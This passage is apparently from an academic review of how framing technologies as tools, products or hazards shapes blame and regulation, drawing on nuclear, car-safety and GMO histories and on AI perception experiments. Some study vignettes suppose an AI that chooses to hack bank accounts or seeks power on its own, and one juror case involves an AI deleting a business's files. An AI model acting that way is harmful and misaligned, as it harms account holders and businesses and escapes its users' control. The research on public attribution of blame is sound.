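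The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a report on the tests in July 1971, and two national television networks covered it that evening. The AEC had just issued interim safety criteria that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet. The criteria allowed fuel to get hundreds of degrees hotter than the temperature at which fuel rods had begun to swell and burst in experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The AEC cancelled funding for those experiments soon after the results began to appear. At public hearings in 1972, the group's Daniel Ford testified that he had found many people inside the AEC's own laboratories who shared the group's concerns.

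Baumgartner and Jones's 1991 article uses civilian nuclear policy to test their argument that an issue's image and the venue that decides it change together. They tracked magazine and newspaper coverage, congressional hearings and regulatory data over several decades. According to the summary of their results in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, attention to nuclear power fell after the government handed the details to experts in the 1950s. It rose again by the 1970s, when negative articles began to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees took up nuclear power, and their hearings became more critical. Courts applied the new environmental law to licences the Atomic Energy Commission had already granted, and states and cities used planning rules to delay new plants.

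Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Regulation passed to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in January 1975, and promotion to a separate energy research agency.

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, cannot have caused the split, because it happened in March 1979, more than four years after the NRC opened. Mass opposition does not explain how the process began either. In a 1971 poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (1994), 58% of Americans were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community. By then, scientists, environmental groups and state officials were already attacking the AEC. A hazard framing did come before the new oversight body, but it came from an active minority.

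Several other explanations remain. Reactors had become much larger since 1957, so the danger itself had grown, and the Union of Concerned Scientists had to scale up the AEC's old accident study to fit the new plants. Energy policy also mattered. President Nixon proposed separating the AEC's functions in 1973, partly to speed up energy research, and the Arab oil embargo that autumn made creating a research agency more urgent. People who wanted more reactors could support the split as readily as people who wanted fewer. The AEC had also placed its regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961, well before the public debate shifted.

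The institution changed even though most of the people who ran it kept their views. *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, a 1983 survey report, found that most regulators, congressional leaders, outside experts and financiers still supported nuclear energy. By then, hearings had become more frequent and more hostile. This supports Baumgartner and Jones's view that policy can change because new people gain a say, even if the original decision-makers largely keep their views.

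The three kinds of institution changed at different times. Oversight changed in 1975, and monitoring expanded after Three Mile Island, when the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data and the industry founded its own body to inspect plants and share reports of failures. The liability cap outlasted both changes. Congress raised the cap and shifted more of the cost from taxpayers to reactor owners, but kept the basic arrangement and in 2024 extended it to 2065. A theory that the blamed party pays would have predicted that the cap would end once the public came to see reactors as dangerous.

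### Car safety

For most of the first half of the twentieth century, American road-safety campaigners concentrated on the driver, whom they called "the nut behind the wheel". Safety institutions reflected this view. States licensed drivers, police enforced traffic rules, and courts made careless motorists pay for the injuries they caused. No federal agency had general authority over car design.

Crash records reinforced the same view, since police forms mostly recorded which driver had broken which rule. In the early 1950s, researchers at Cornell University began asking police and doctors which part of the car had injured each person. The answers included steering columns, dashboards and doors that burst open, throwing people onto the road. Safety researchers came to speak of a "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car a moment after the car hits something else.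 The manufacturer had a good deal of control over this second collision, even if a driver had caused the first.

This research reached politicians through a few advocates. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then an academic and later a senator, published a magazine article in 1959 that treated road deaths as an epidemic. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the subject in 1965, and that November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused manufacturers of neglecting safety in their designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee on national television in March 1966.

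Both chambers of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966. The Act authorised federal safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. The agency that enforced it became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970. President Johnson signed a second law on the same day, the Highway Safety Act, which pushed states to improve driver education, licensing and traffic enforcement. Congress thus kept the version of the instrument framing that treats the car as a tool its user must handle safely, and added the version that treats it as a product its maker must make safe.

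At about the same time, courts began to widen car manufacturers' liability for crash injuries. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer had no duty to make a car safe to crash in, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another federal appeals court held that crashes were foreseeable and that manufacturers had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. Under the 1966 Act, meeting a federal standard also did not excuse a company from common-law liability. Car manufacturers therefore faced new federal rules and wider liability together, unlike nuclear companies, which had received a cap on liability along with their regulator.

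The Cornell project introduced a new way of collecting data before the framing changed, and it supplied much of the evidence for the change. A complete federal record came only after the law, when NHTSA, the institution that followed the new framing, began a census of fatal crashes in 1975. The census, now called the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, collects more data of the same kind, recording details of the vehicle and the people in it as well as what the driver did.

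Rising road deaths can explain why Congress wanted to act, but not why it regulated car design as well as drivers. Deaths in the United States rose from about 36,000 in 1960 to about 51,000 in 1966, and Congress might have acted on those numbers whoever people blamed. But in the 1930s, the death rate per mile was more than double that of 1966, and Congress left car design alone.

New knowledge is a stronger rival explanation. Nobody could write a sensible standard for steering columns before researchers had shown that the columns killed people and engineers had built ones that collapsed on impact. On this account, the research produced both the framing and the law, and "the car is to blame" summarized the researchers' findings. The scandal over Nader and the large Democratic majority elected in 1964 probably also helped the law pass. I don't expect the records of a single law to separate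 these influences, so the case for framing rests mainly on the fit between the new account of blame and the particular remedies Congress chose.

Blame later moved partly back to the driver. Mothers Against Drunk Driving began its campaign in 1980, and in 1984 New York became the first state to require adults to wear seat belts. NHTSA kept its powers over car design throughout, so an agency founded under one framing can evidently survive a partial return to the older one.

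### Genetically modified organisms

The United States and the European Union (EU) adopted different rules for much the same genetically modified crops, so this case holds the technology constant better than the other two.

Genetic engineering was initially framed as something closer to a created hazard on both sides of the Atlantic, and scientists were the first to promote this framing. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, researchers met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines, which covered experiments because of the technique they used.

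American policy then moved towards regulating the finished product. In 1986 the White House published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among agencies that already regulated food, pesticides and plant pests. Its main principle was that regulators should judge a modified organism by its characteristics and intended use, whatever method produced it. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced it would treat most foods from modified plants like other foods and invited companies to consult it voluntarily.

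The EU based its rules on the process used to alter an organism's genes. A 1990 directive defined genetically modified organisms by that process and required official consent before anyone released one into the environment.

A breeder can make oilseed rape resistant to weedkiller by inserting a gene, or by exposing seeds to chemicals or radiation and selecting a useful mutation. Either plant might spread its resistance to weeds. A regulator who judges the product would consider that risk in both cases, but the EU directive on genetically modified organisms required consent only for the first plant. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that plants made with newer gene-editing techniques fell under the rules, while those from older mutation methods with a long safety record remained exempt.

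The process approach came with heavier institutions. EU rules adopted between 2001 and 2003 required companies to monitor genetically modified organisms after release, trace them through the food chain and label foods that contained them. A 2004 directive made businesses that released such organisms strictly liable for certain environmental damage. In the United States, no special liability rule for modified crops applied, and farmers relied on ordinary lawsuits. These could still lead to large payments. After traces of an unapproved modified rice were found in the American supply in 2006 and exports suffered, the developer, Bayer, eventually agreed to pay growers up to $750 million.

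The properties of the organisms cannot explain this contrast, because companies wanted to sell the same varieties in both markets. Public alarm in Europe cannot explain how it began either, because the process approach had been law since the 1990 directive. The British government announced a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness in March 1996, and the first large shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe later that year. These events help to explain why the EU stopped approving new modified crops in the late 1990s and then tightened its rules.

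Existing institutions explain much of the original difference. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation and had experienced agencies with broad powers, so describing modified crops as ordinary products let it avoid asking Congress for a new law. In Europe, Denmark had passed its own gene technology law in 1986 and other countries were preparing theirs. Differing national rules would have obstructed the common market, and a directive about the technique let European officials harmonise them. Commercial interests reinforced the difference, since American seed companies and exporting farmers had more to gain from quick approval than their European counterparts.

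Calling US regulation of genetically modified organisms "product-based" and EU regulation "process-based" exaggerates the difference. The US Department of Agriculture's 1987 rules often applied because a developer had used DNA from a plant pest, which is partly a question of method. EU assessors also examine each organism's characteristics before anyone may release it. And the EU does not regulate every technology by process. Its AI Act, for example, takes a product-safety approach.

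### Sequence, mechanism and the choice of cases

Dates are the strongest evidence in these histories because they can rule out causes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already existed when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and the EU's process rule was already in place before the mad cow crisis, so neither event can explain them. It is harder to show from dates that one event caused another. Criticism of the Atomic Energy Commission came before its abolition, but so did larger reactors and an oil embargo.

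Detailed histories can also show a plausible mechanism. In the car case, researchers changed the question on a form, advocates used the answers to blame manufacturers, and Congress regulated the car parts the research had identified. Each step left records that a historian can check. The mechanism was different in the biotechnology case, where officials preferred a description that suited the powers they had or the law they needed. A historian who knew only one of these cases could confidently draw a misleading general theory from it.

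There are few cases, and scholars know how each one ended before they choose it. Nuclear power and car safety attract attention partly because their institutions changed dramatically. Tobacco is a less clear example. *Punctuated Equilibrium* dates the new image of smoking as a cause of disease to the Surgeon General's report of 1964, but describes US tobacco control as comprehensive only by the 2000s. The Food and Drug Administration gained general authority over cigarettes in 2009. Someone who started with tobacco might conclude that a well-funded industry can withstand a change of framing for more than forty years.

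Baumgartner and Jones responded to the selection problem by moving from case studies to large datasets. *Punctuated Equilibrium* describes their analysis of about 3,300 annual changes in US government budgets since the Second World War. If budgets only changed gradually, about 15 to 20 of these changes should have been extreme, but 75 were increases of more than 160%. The analysis confirms that policy tends to stay stable and then change suddenly, in far more areas than anyone could select by hand. But budget figures do not show how people described an issue that year, so we cannot use the larger sample to determine how many of those jumps followed a new framing.

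## Experiments on blame, remedies and legislators' attention

Experiments can compare the effects of different descriptions on a small scale, whereas histories cannot show what Congress would have done if people had described reactors or cars differently. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions, so a reliable difference between the groups' answers must come from what they read. But the answers are opinions, usually given within minutes, and they do not lead to new agencies or payments of damages.

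Petersen and Almor kept the events in their "Dr. A.I." story the same and changed only who appeared to be acting. Other researchers change the events, for example by letting an AI choose its own methods. Those experiments are weaker tests of framing, because people may have good reason to judge different events differently.

### Natural and human-caused harm

Stone's theory of causal stories implies that people will see a harm differently once they attribute it to someone's decision. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) reported four relevant experiments in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*. Participants judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. They also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. Siegrist and Sütterlin's explanation is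 that people's feelings about a hazard affect how they interpret new facts about it.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues also found in 1993 that environmental emergencies upset people more when humans had caused them. Economists have found that people say they would pay more to repair environmental damage when humans caused it, and call this the outrage effect.

The bird-death comparison contrasts an outside hazard with human causes in general. It does not separate the other three versions, because an oil company may have been careless or may have taken every precaution with a cargo that is always dangerous. The nuclear-solar comparison varies the technology rather than its description, so it mainly shows how much an existing reputation matters.

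These results fit the disasters that Birkland studied, where governments spread the cost of an earthquake but charged the oil industry for a spill. They are harder to apply to AI because people build it. Anyone who wants to present AI as an outside hazard has to make a manufactured hazard seem like a natural one, and none of these experiments tested whether readers would accept that.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

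In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), students read a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version called crime a beast preying on the city, and the other called it a virus infecting the city. Both gave the same statistics. The students then said what Addison should do.

About three-quarters of those who read about crime described as a beast wanted more enforcement, such as extra police. Among those who read about crime described as a virus, 56% wanted more enforcement and 44% suggested social reforms, according to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?* When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked students which parts of the text had influenced them most, the vast majority circled the numbers and only 3% circled the metaphor.

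Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) disputed the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, after four follow-up experiments found no difference between the metaphors. They added a version with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. Readers moved towards enforcement whichever version they saw, which suggests that the shift came from reading about crime rather than from the metaphor. However, Christmann and Göhring reproduced the original study's main result in German in 2016.

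Part of the disagreement is over whether the version without a metaphor is a neutral baseline, since replacing "beast" with a plain word also changes how vivid and alarming the report is. The original team later repeated the experiment and found that the metaphors still made some difference, although general opinion on crime had shifted since the first study. The safest reading is that the effect exists but is small and easily lost.

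Beasts and viruses are both hazards, so this experiment did not vary who was in control. It is useful here because it measured which remedies people chose instead of blame. If the effect is real, two hazard framings of the same problem can lead people to prefer different policies, although a simple vote here would have favoured enforcement under either metaphor.

### AI as a tool or an agent

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for more than $430,000, and people argued over who deserved the credit. In an early experiment on AI, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein and colleagues found that people who saw the AI as more human-like assigned it more responsibility. Calling the system an agent instead of a tool made it seem more human-like and changed how readers divided credit among the people involved.

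The "tool" wording matches the user's tool version, with the artist as the user. The "agent" wording has no exact counterpart among the four versions because it makes the AI the responsible party, and an AI cannot pay damages or appear before a regulator. The experiment was also about credit for a success, which people may divide differently from blame for an injury.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested wording with much longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. About half read versions that described the system in human terms. One of these called recommendation systems "smart engines" that make predictions, while the plain version described them as sets of algorithms that "companies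 use to make predictions".

Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also said whether humans might lose control of AI and how well safety testing works.

The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. The articles on recommendation systems came close to comparing AI described as an actor with AI described as its maker's product, because the plain version kept mentioning companies. Even so, the evidence favoured no difference in how responsible readers held developers.

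Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). The evidence favoured little or no change in how responsible they held users and developers for AI's harms, and the results on loss of control were inconclusive.

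These readers also used slightly more human-like language when they later described a chatbot conversation, although the evidence for this was weak (a Bayes factor of 2.7). If the result holds up, worry about AI may be a cause as well as an effect of describing it as an agent.

People respond far more strongly when the events change. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado had about 160 people each read one of three stories about an AI that hacks bank accounts. The stories differed in how much the AI decided for itself, and participants rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100.

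| What happened | AI as a cause | User as a cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek power and hacked banks to get money | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants treated the AI as the user's tool only when the user gave complete orders. Once the AI chose the method, most of the blame moved to the AI. The AI's share of the blame did not rise further when it also chose the goal, even though many people would call the AI in that last story "rogue".

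A later experiment in the series added a developer, who had either ignored worrying results from security tests or never run the tests. Participants saw this developer as a major cause of the theft. Compared with people who had read the story without a developer, they rated the AI about the same but the user as less of a cause, especially when the AI had chosen to hack. In the invented newspaper story about the pharmacy, mentioning a careless software company could therefore lead readers to blame the pharmacy considerably less. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the maker's product framing, though, because the new story added misconduct as well as a new character.

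When the same researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack banks, the person scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. People apparently expect more of a human who could have refused.

In the first study in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in the processing of bank loans. Those with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 on average, against 40.8 for those with a human teammate, a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The proposed explanation is that people think an AI has less autonomy than a colleague. The experiment varied the teammate, not how the AI was described, but it suggests that people who work with AI tend to see it as a tool and hold themselves more responsible for mistakes.

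These experiments show how people distribute blame, but none included questions about regulation. Someone who blames a developer might want a lawsuit, a licensing system or just an apology.

### Blame when the law excludes the AI

Courts do not allow jurors to assign fault to an AI, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines who gets the blame instead. In the study, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, and each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself.

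Thirty-six percent of jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted a business's files. The juror saw no reason to blame the company behind the AI separately. The researchers then told all the jurors that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

Three jurors in the manuscript case show how differently people responded. All three had started by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

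| Juror's second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Blame moves to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The third juror left the company with less of the fault than it had when the AI shared it.

In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than they would have had if the company had taken over the AI's whole share. After allowing for jurors who scaled up everyone else's share, the figure was 27%. Some of the remaining jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no comparison group that answered twice without the instruction about the AI.

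The instruction barred jurors from blaming the AI, so they mainly had to choose between treating it as the user's tool and treating it as the maker's product. Their answers support Brookings' advice to name the developer in statutes, because only ruling out blame for the AI can shift blame to the user, or even the injured person, as well as the developer.

In the last stage, jurors learned how their percentages would translate into money. Under some rules, for example, a victim with any share of the fault receives nothing. Jurors rarely moved a percentage across such a threshold, and those who did gave reasons other than the money. This is slight evidence that people don't adjust their account of an event to suit the institution that will use it.

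### Messages about danger and support for regulation

A few experiments have measured policy preferences about AI directly. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues used a nationally representative online survey to compare how a "social progress" message and a "Pandora's box" message affected opinions on developing, funding and banning AI. People who read about social progress supported AI more. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect on their own, but the effect of the text depended partly on the picture beside it.

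Pandora's box is a good image of a created hazard, since someone opens the box and nobody can put the contents back. The "social progress" message presents AI as an instrument. But that message is also positive and the Pandora's box message is negative, so the difference in tone could explain the entire result.

In 2025 the economist Abel Brodeur reported an online experiment in which participants read messages about AI's effect on the environment. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies, whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them made little difference. This is the most direct evidence that a message about harm can increase support for regulation, but the messages differed in how harmful they made AI seem, not in whether they said anyone could control it.

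Some critics worry that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People saw headlines about catastrophe, about present harms or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more. The headlines also varied the scale and timing of the harm, so the experiments did not test any of the four versions directly.

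*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) nevertheless advises campaigners to emphasise everyday harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. It argues that these harms bring more people into politics and create demand for regulation. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because a message that leaves people's other concerns intact can still fail to make them write to a politician. The argument relies on survey data from five countries about who is receptive, which cannot show that such a campaign would lead to a law.

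### Emails to state legislators

Most of these participants were members of the public, but Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran an experiment on working politicians. Together with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received background on the think tank. Some emails also presented AI as an ethical matter, and others as an economic one.

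The experiment measured engagement, such as clicking on links in the email. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories increased it by 34%. These are relative increases, so they can look large even if few offices responded. Engagement was higher in states with more professional legislatures and in those with less previous experience of AI.

The ethical and economic emails attracted equal interest regardless of party, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), which summarises the results. The article concludes that the framing of AI policy is still unsettled.

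The contrast between ethics and economics concerns what is at stake, and either could accompany any of the four versions. An economic email, for example, might call AI a tool for local businesses or a threat to local jobs. The experiment shows that the form of a message affects whether legislators' offices pay attention, but it therefore does not test the instrument and hazard framings, and nobody appears to have tested those on legislators.

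Clicks are also weak evidence of how legislators will vote. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) came closer to measuring votes by using field experiments to test how staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion affect the positions legislators take. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by giving some legislators a briefing that describes it as a product and others one that describes it as a hazard, then recording which bills they sponsor.

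### Does talk of unstoppable AI weaken demand for regulation?

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, says that one kind of hazard framing backfires. Its chief executive, Nat Kendall-Taylor (2026), argues in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* that when supporters of regulation talk about AI as if nobody can stop it, people see no point in trying to govern it. One example is a senator who compared the Senate to a glacier and AI's risks to a "rushing stream".

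This amounts to claiming that the outside-hazard version reduces support for oversight. It differs from the earlier prediction, based on Stone's theory, that people who blame nobody for a danger may still want an agency or a warning system, just as people prepare for hurricanes they don't expect to stop. To become resigned, they would also have to believe that preparation is useless.

FrameWorks began with two-hour interviews with 25 Americans, reported in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021). Participants often compared technology to simple tools such as spoons and hammers, and they blamed any harm on the person using it. They accepted that government should restrain "bad actors", but they also relied on training for users and on technology companies regulating themselves. Some thought AI would almost inevitably replace human work.

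FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports tests of messages in 100 short interviews, six focus groups and three survey experiments. The clearest shift away from fatalism came in the interviews and focus groups. Some participants who had argued that AI could one day take over began to talk about it as something people can control after reading that it has no awareness or consciousness. In the interviews, a message that AI "amplifies" society's biases led participants to suggest government regulation, training for programmers and media literacy lessons.

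The survey experiments involved 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. According to FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, one message explained that people choose an AI system's data, design it, check it and interpret its results. A second version added that these people's biases affect the results. Compared with people who read nothing, readers of the first version scored about 4% lower on a measure of the belief that AI does not need humans, and readers of the second scored about 6% lower. This directly tests an instrument framing that covers both makers and users.

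The questionnaires also asked participants to rate policies that closely match the three kinds of institution: a US Department of Artificial Intelligence, a right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm, and compulsory independent audits of training data. But the published graphs show only changes in how people understood AI and its biases, not support for these policies. None of the survey messages portrayed AI as unstoppable, so the experiments could not have shown that such talk weakens demand for regulation. That conclusion is an inference from the interviews and focus groups.

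FrameWorks also has a stake in the answer. Its toolkit for advocates, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), aims to increase support for "strong, accountable governance of AI". It advises them not to portray AI as an unstoppable force or leave individuals to deal with AI on their own. In terms of the four versions, it warns against the outside hazard and the user's tool, and recommends a broader form of the maker's product that includes governments and other institutions using AI.

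The evidence against framing AI as the user's tool is stronger than the evidence against framing it as an outside hazard, because the interviews in 2021 showed people reasoning from "tool" to "bad actors". Some facts even count against the concern about the hazard framing, since alarm has not obviously led to resignation. Kendall-Taylor cites a Gallup poll in which 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, and also says that calls to do something about AI are growing louder.

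Both could be true if danger and control have separate effects. Brodeur's negative messages may have increased support for regulation because they described a harm that government could plausibly reduce. To test this, a researcher would need four messages, each combining a mild or severe danger with a controllable or uncontrollable technology. The experiments described here vary only one of these factors or change both together.

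### From an opinion to an institution

Participants in Hou and colleagues' study took 38 minutes on average to finish the task, including the reading. Institutions take years to develop, and there is little evidence on whether these effects last that long. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, says controlled and long-term research is still needed on this point.

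The gap could make framing look either weaker or stronger than it is. A person who reads "the AI decided" in thousands of articles may slowly change their mind in a way that a single session cannot detect. But most of these participants read only one description, while people outside the laboratory also hear opposing ones. If a company calls AI a "tool" and a campaigner calls it a "threat", the effects might cancel out.

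Public opinion must also pass through parties, committees and elections before it becomes law. For *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and followed debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI policy in the United States seemed bipartisan, but later developments have made that less certain. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) argues that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If so, a framing that persuades individual readers could still fail once it becomes associated with one party.

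Even strong public support for an AI agency leaves most of its design undecided. Voters who want one have not said whether it should license systems before release, how large its budget should be or which failures companies must report. Officials, lawyers and lobbyists usually settle those details, not the people who answer online surveys.

Jury trials are the main exception, because a shift in blame far too small to create an agency could still decide a lawsuit. When jurors divide the fault, their percentages directly help determine what the victim receives. Where a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing, raising that share from 0% to 5% costs the victim the entire award. Real jurors may be harder to influence than someone reading alone at a computer, though, because they hear from lawyers and discuss the case with one another.

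## Policy documents and public statements: who uses which framing

The experiments used descriptions of AI that researchers wrote for them. Other researchers have collected committee reports, national strategies, speeches and manifestos to find out how officials, companies and campaigners describe AI in practice. These studies can show which descriptions go with which proposals, but seldom whether the description or the proposal came first.

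### How researchers code a framing

Coding a text means assigning its passages to categories. Researchers choose a set of documents, write a codebook that defines the categories, and use it to code the documents. In a careful study, two people code the same passages separately and compare their answers.

The share of passages on which they agree can mislead, because two coders who call almost everything "instrument" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

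κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 passages, and each labels 70 passages "instrument" and 30 "hazard". By chance alone, they would both choose "instrument" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both choose "hazard" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), for a total of 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The 80% figure makes the coders look more consistent than they are because it includes agreement expected by chance.

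Codebooks also differ from study to study, which makes results hard to compare. In *Narrative Frames*, Daniel Stone (2026) tries to solve this with a standard list of metaphor frames. He grouped the 685 metaphors in the MetaNet database by their imagery, checked the groups against 82 published studies of political language, and arrived at 49 frames, such as WAR, JOURNEY and MACHINE.

Some metaphors fit two frames. "The path of a boat" could be a journey or a means of transport, and Stone chose JOURNEY because the phrase stresses movement and direction. He also lists "Deploying AI Safety" as an example of WAR, although "deploy" is also the ordinary software term for releasing a program. Another coder could reasonably leave that phrase out, and Stone suggests that future research test agreement between coders.

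None of the 49 frames is called TOOL. A coder would probably put "AI is a tool" under MACHINE or OBJECT, and neither label shows whether the user or the maker is in control. The list sorts metaphors by what they depict, so anyone interested in control must also ask of each passage who acts, who could have prevented the harm, who is accountable for it, and what the writer wants done.

### A passage from New Jersey, coded twice

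New Jersey's AI task force reported to the state's governor in 2024. One passage, quoted by Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, responds to people who would rather wait until they understand generative AI better. Two sensible coders might treat it like this:

| Words in the report | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| "AI technologies are evolving rapidly" | Background information, with no framing | Outside hazard, because the technology changes by itself and no developer appears |
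| "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay" | User's tool, because the State has to learn how to use it | Urgency only, with nothing about control |
| "The longer the State takes to expand adoption, the harder it will become" | User's tool, because the State decides and bears the cost of its decision | Outside hazard, because the State can prepare for AI but cannot prevent it |

The coders disagree about the word "evolving", which B treats as a claim that AI develops without anyone's help and A treats as a figure of speech. They also disagree about what counts as a harm. The passage's only warning is about falling behind, which A accepts as a harm to the user, but B might object that a hazard framing requires a danger that comes from AI itself.

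Context could settle part of the dispute. Elsewhere the task force directs agencies to make sure people "remain actively involved" when they use generative AI. This favours A, because it assumes officials can supervise the systems they buy. But a coder who must judge each passage on its own would have to ignore this instruction.

"Control" is ambiguous here, because people may be unable to stop a technology from spreading but still able to control each instance of it. For example, nobody could have prevented the spread of mobile phones, but every owner can switch one off. The New Jersey passage presents AI's spread as unavoidable and contains almost nothing about how the systems behave. The best code for it is probably "user's tool", with a separate code for inevitable adoption.

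### Committees in 18 US states

Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 US states had set up AI committees. They analysed the reports from all 18 that had published one. Several researchers drafted the codebook from seven of the reports, then one of them coded the full set and presented the findings to the others for agreement. This is a weaker check than having two people code every report separately, because it is easier to accept a colleague's answer than to reach the same one independently.

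The researchers gave each report up to two points for discussing benefits and up to two for discussing risks in each of nine areas, such as health or education. Across all the reports, an area could score up to 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

The researchers then compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly academic. Of those documents, 48% discuss AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, but none of the 18 state reports does. Loss of human agency appears in 33% of the documents and 5% of the reports. A larger share of the reports than of the documents discuss systems that work less well for some groups of people (50% against 17%) and systems whose workings are hard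 to understand (50% against 33%).

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because the repository contains only documents written to classify risks. The reports also span several years, and Vermont's dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, when fewer politicians had reason to think about AI with goals of its own.

Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that the committees saw AI as "an unstoppable force". Oklahoma's committee wrote that AI could revolutionise society, and Massachusetts's described the present as an "inflection point". But these remarks concern AI's spread, and the committees never described AI as having its own goals, which suggests they thought people could manage the systems. Of the four versions, most of this fits the user's tool, with the state government and its residents as the users.

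The recommendations fit that reading. Committees often proposed teaching people about AI, assessing risks before and during use, and keeping a human involved in decisions. They hardly considered slowing or refusing adoption, the omission Kaminski associates with the word "risk". Their proposals still varied widely. Texas's council wanted mandatory risk assessments for high-risk systems in government and business, Connecticut's group wanted a permanent advisory committee, and Vermont's task force advised against any new AI-specific regulation. Because all three largely shared the same framing, it cannot explain these differences.

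Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. Committees therefore seem to matter for legislation, although a legislature that already wants such a law has a good reason to set up a committee first.

### Governments in Africa

African governments also put development first. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. They read each text in full because they judged the collection too small and too varied for software to sort reliably.

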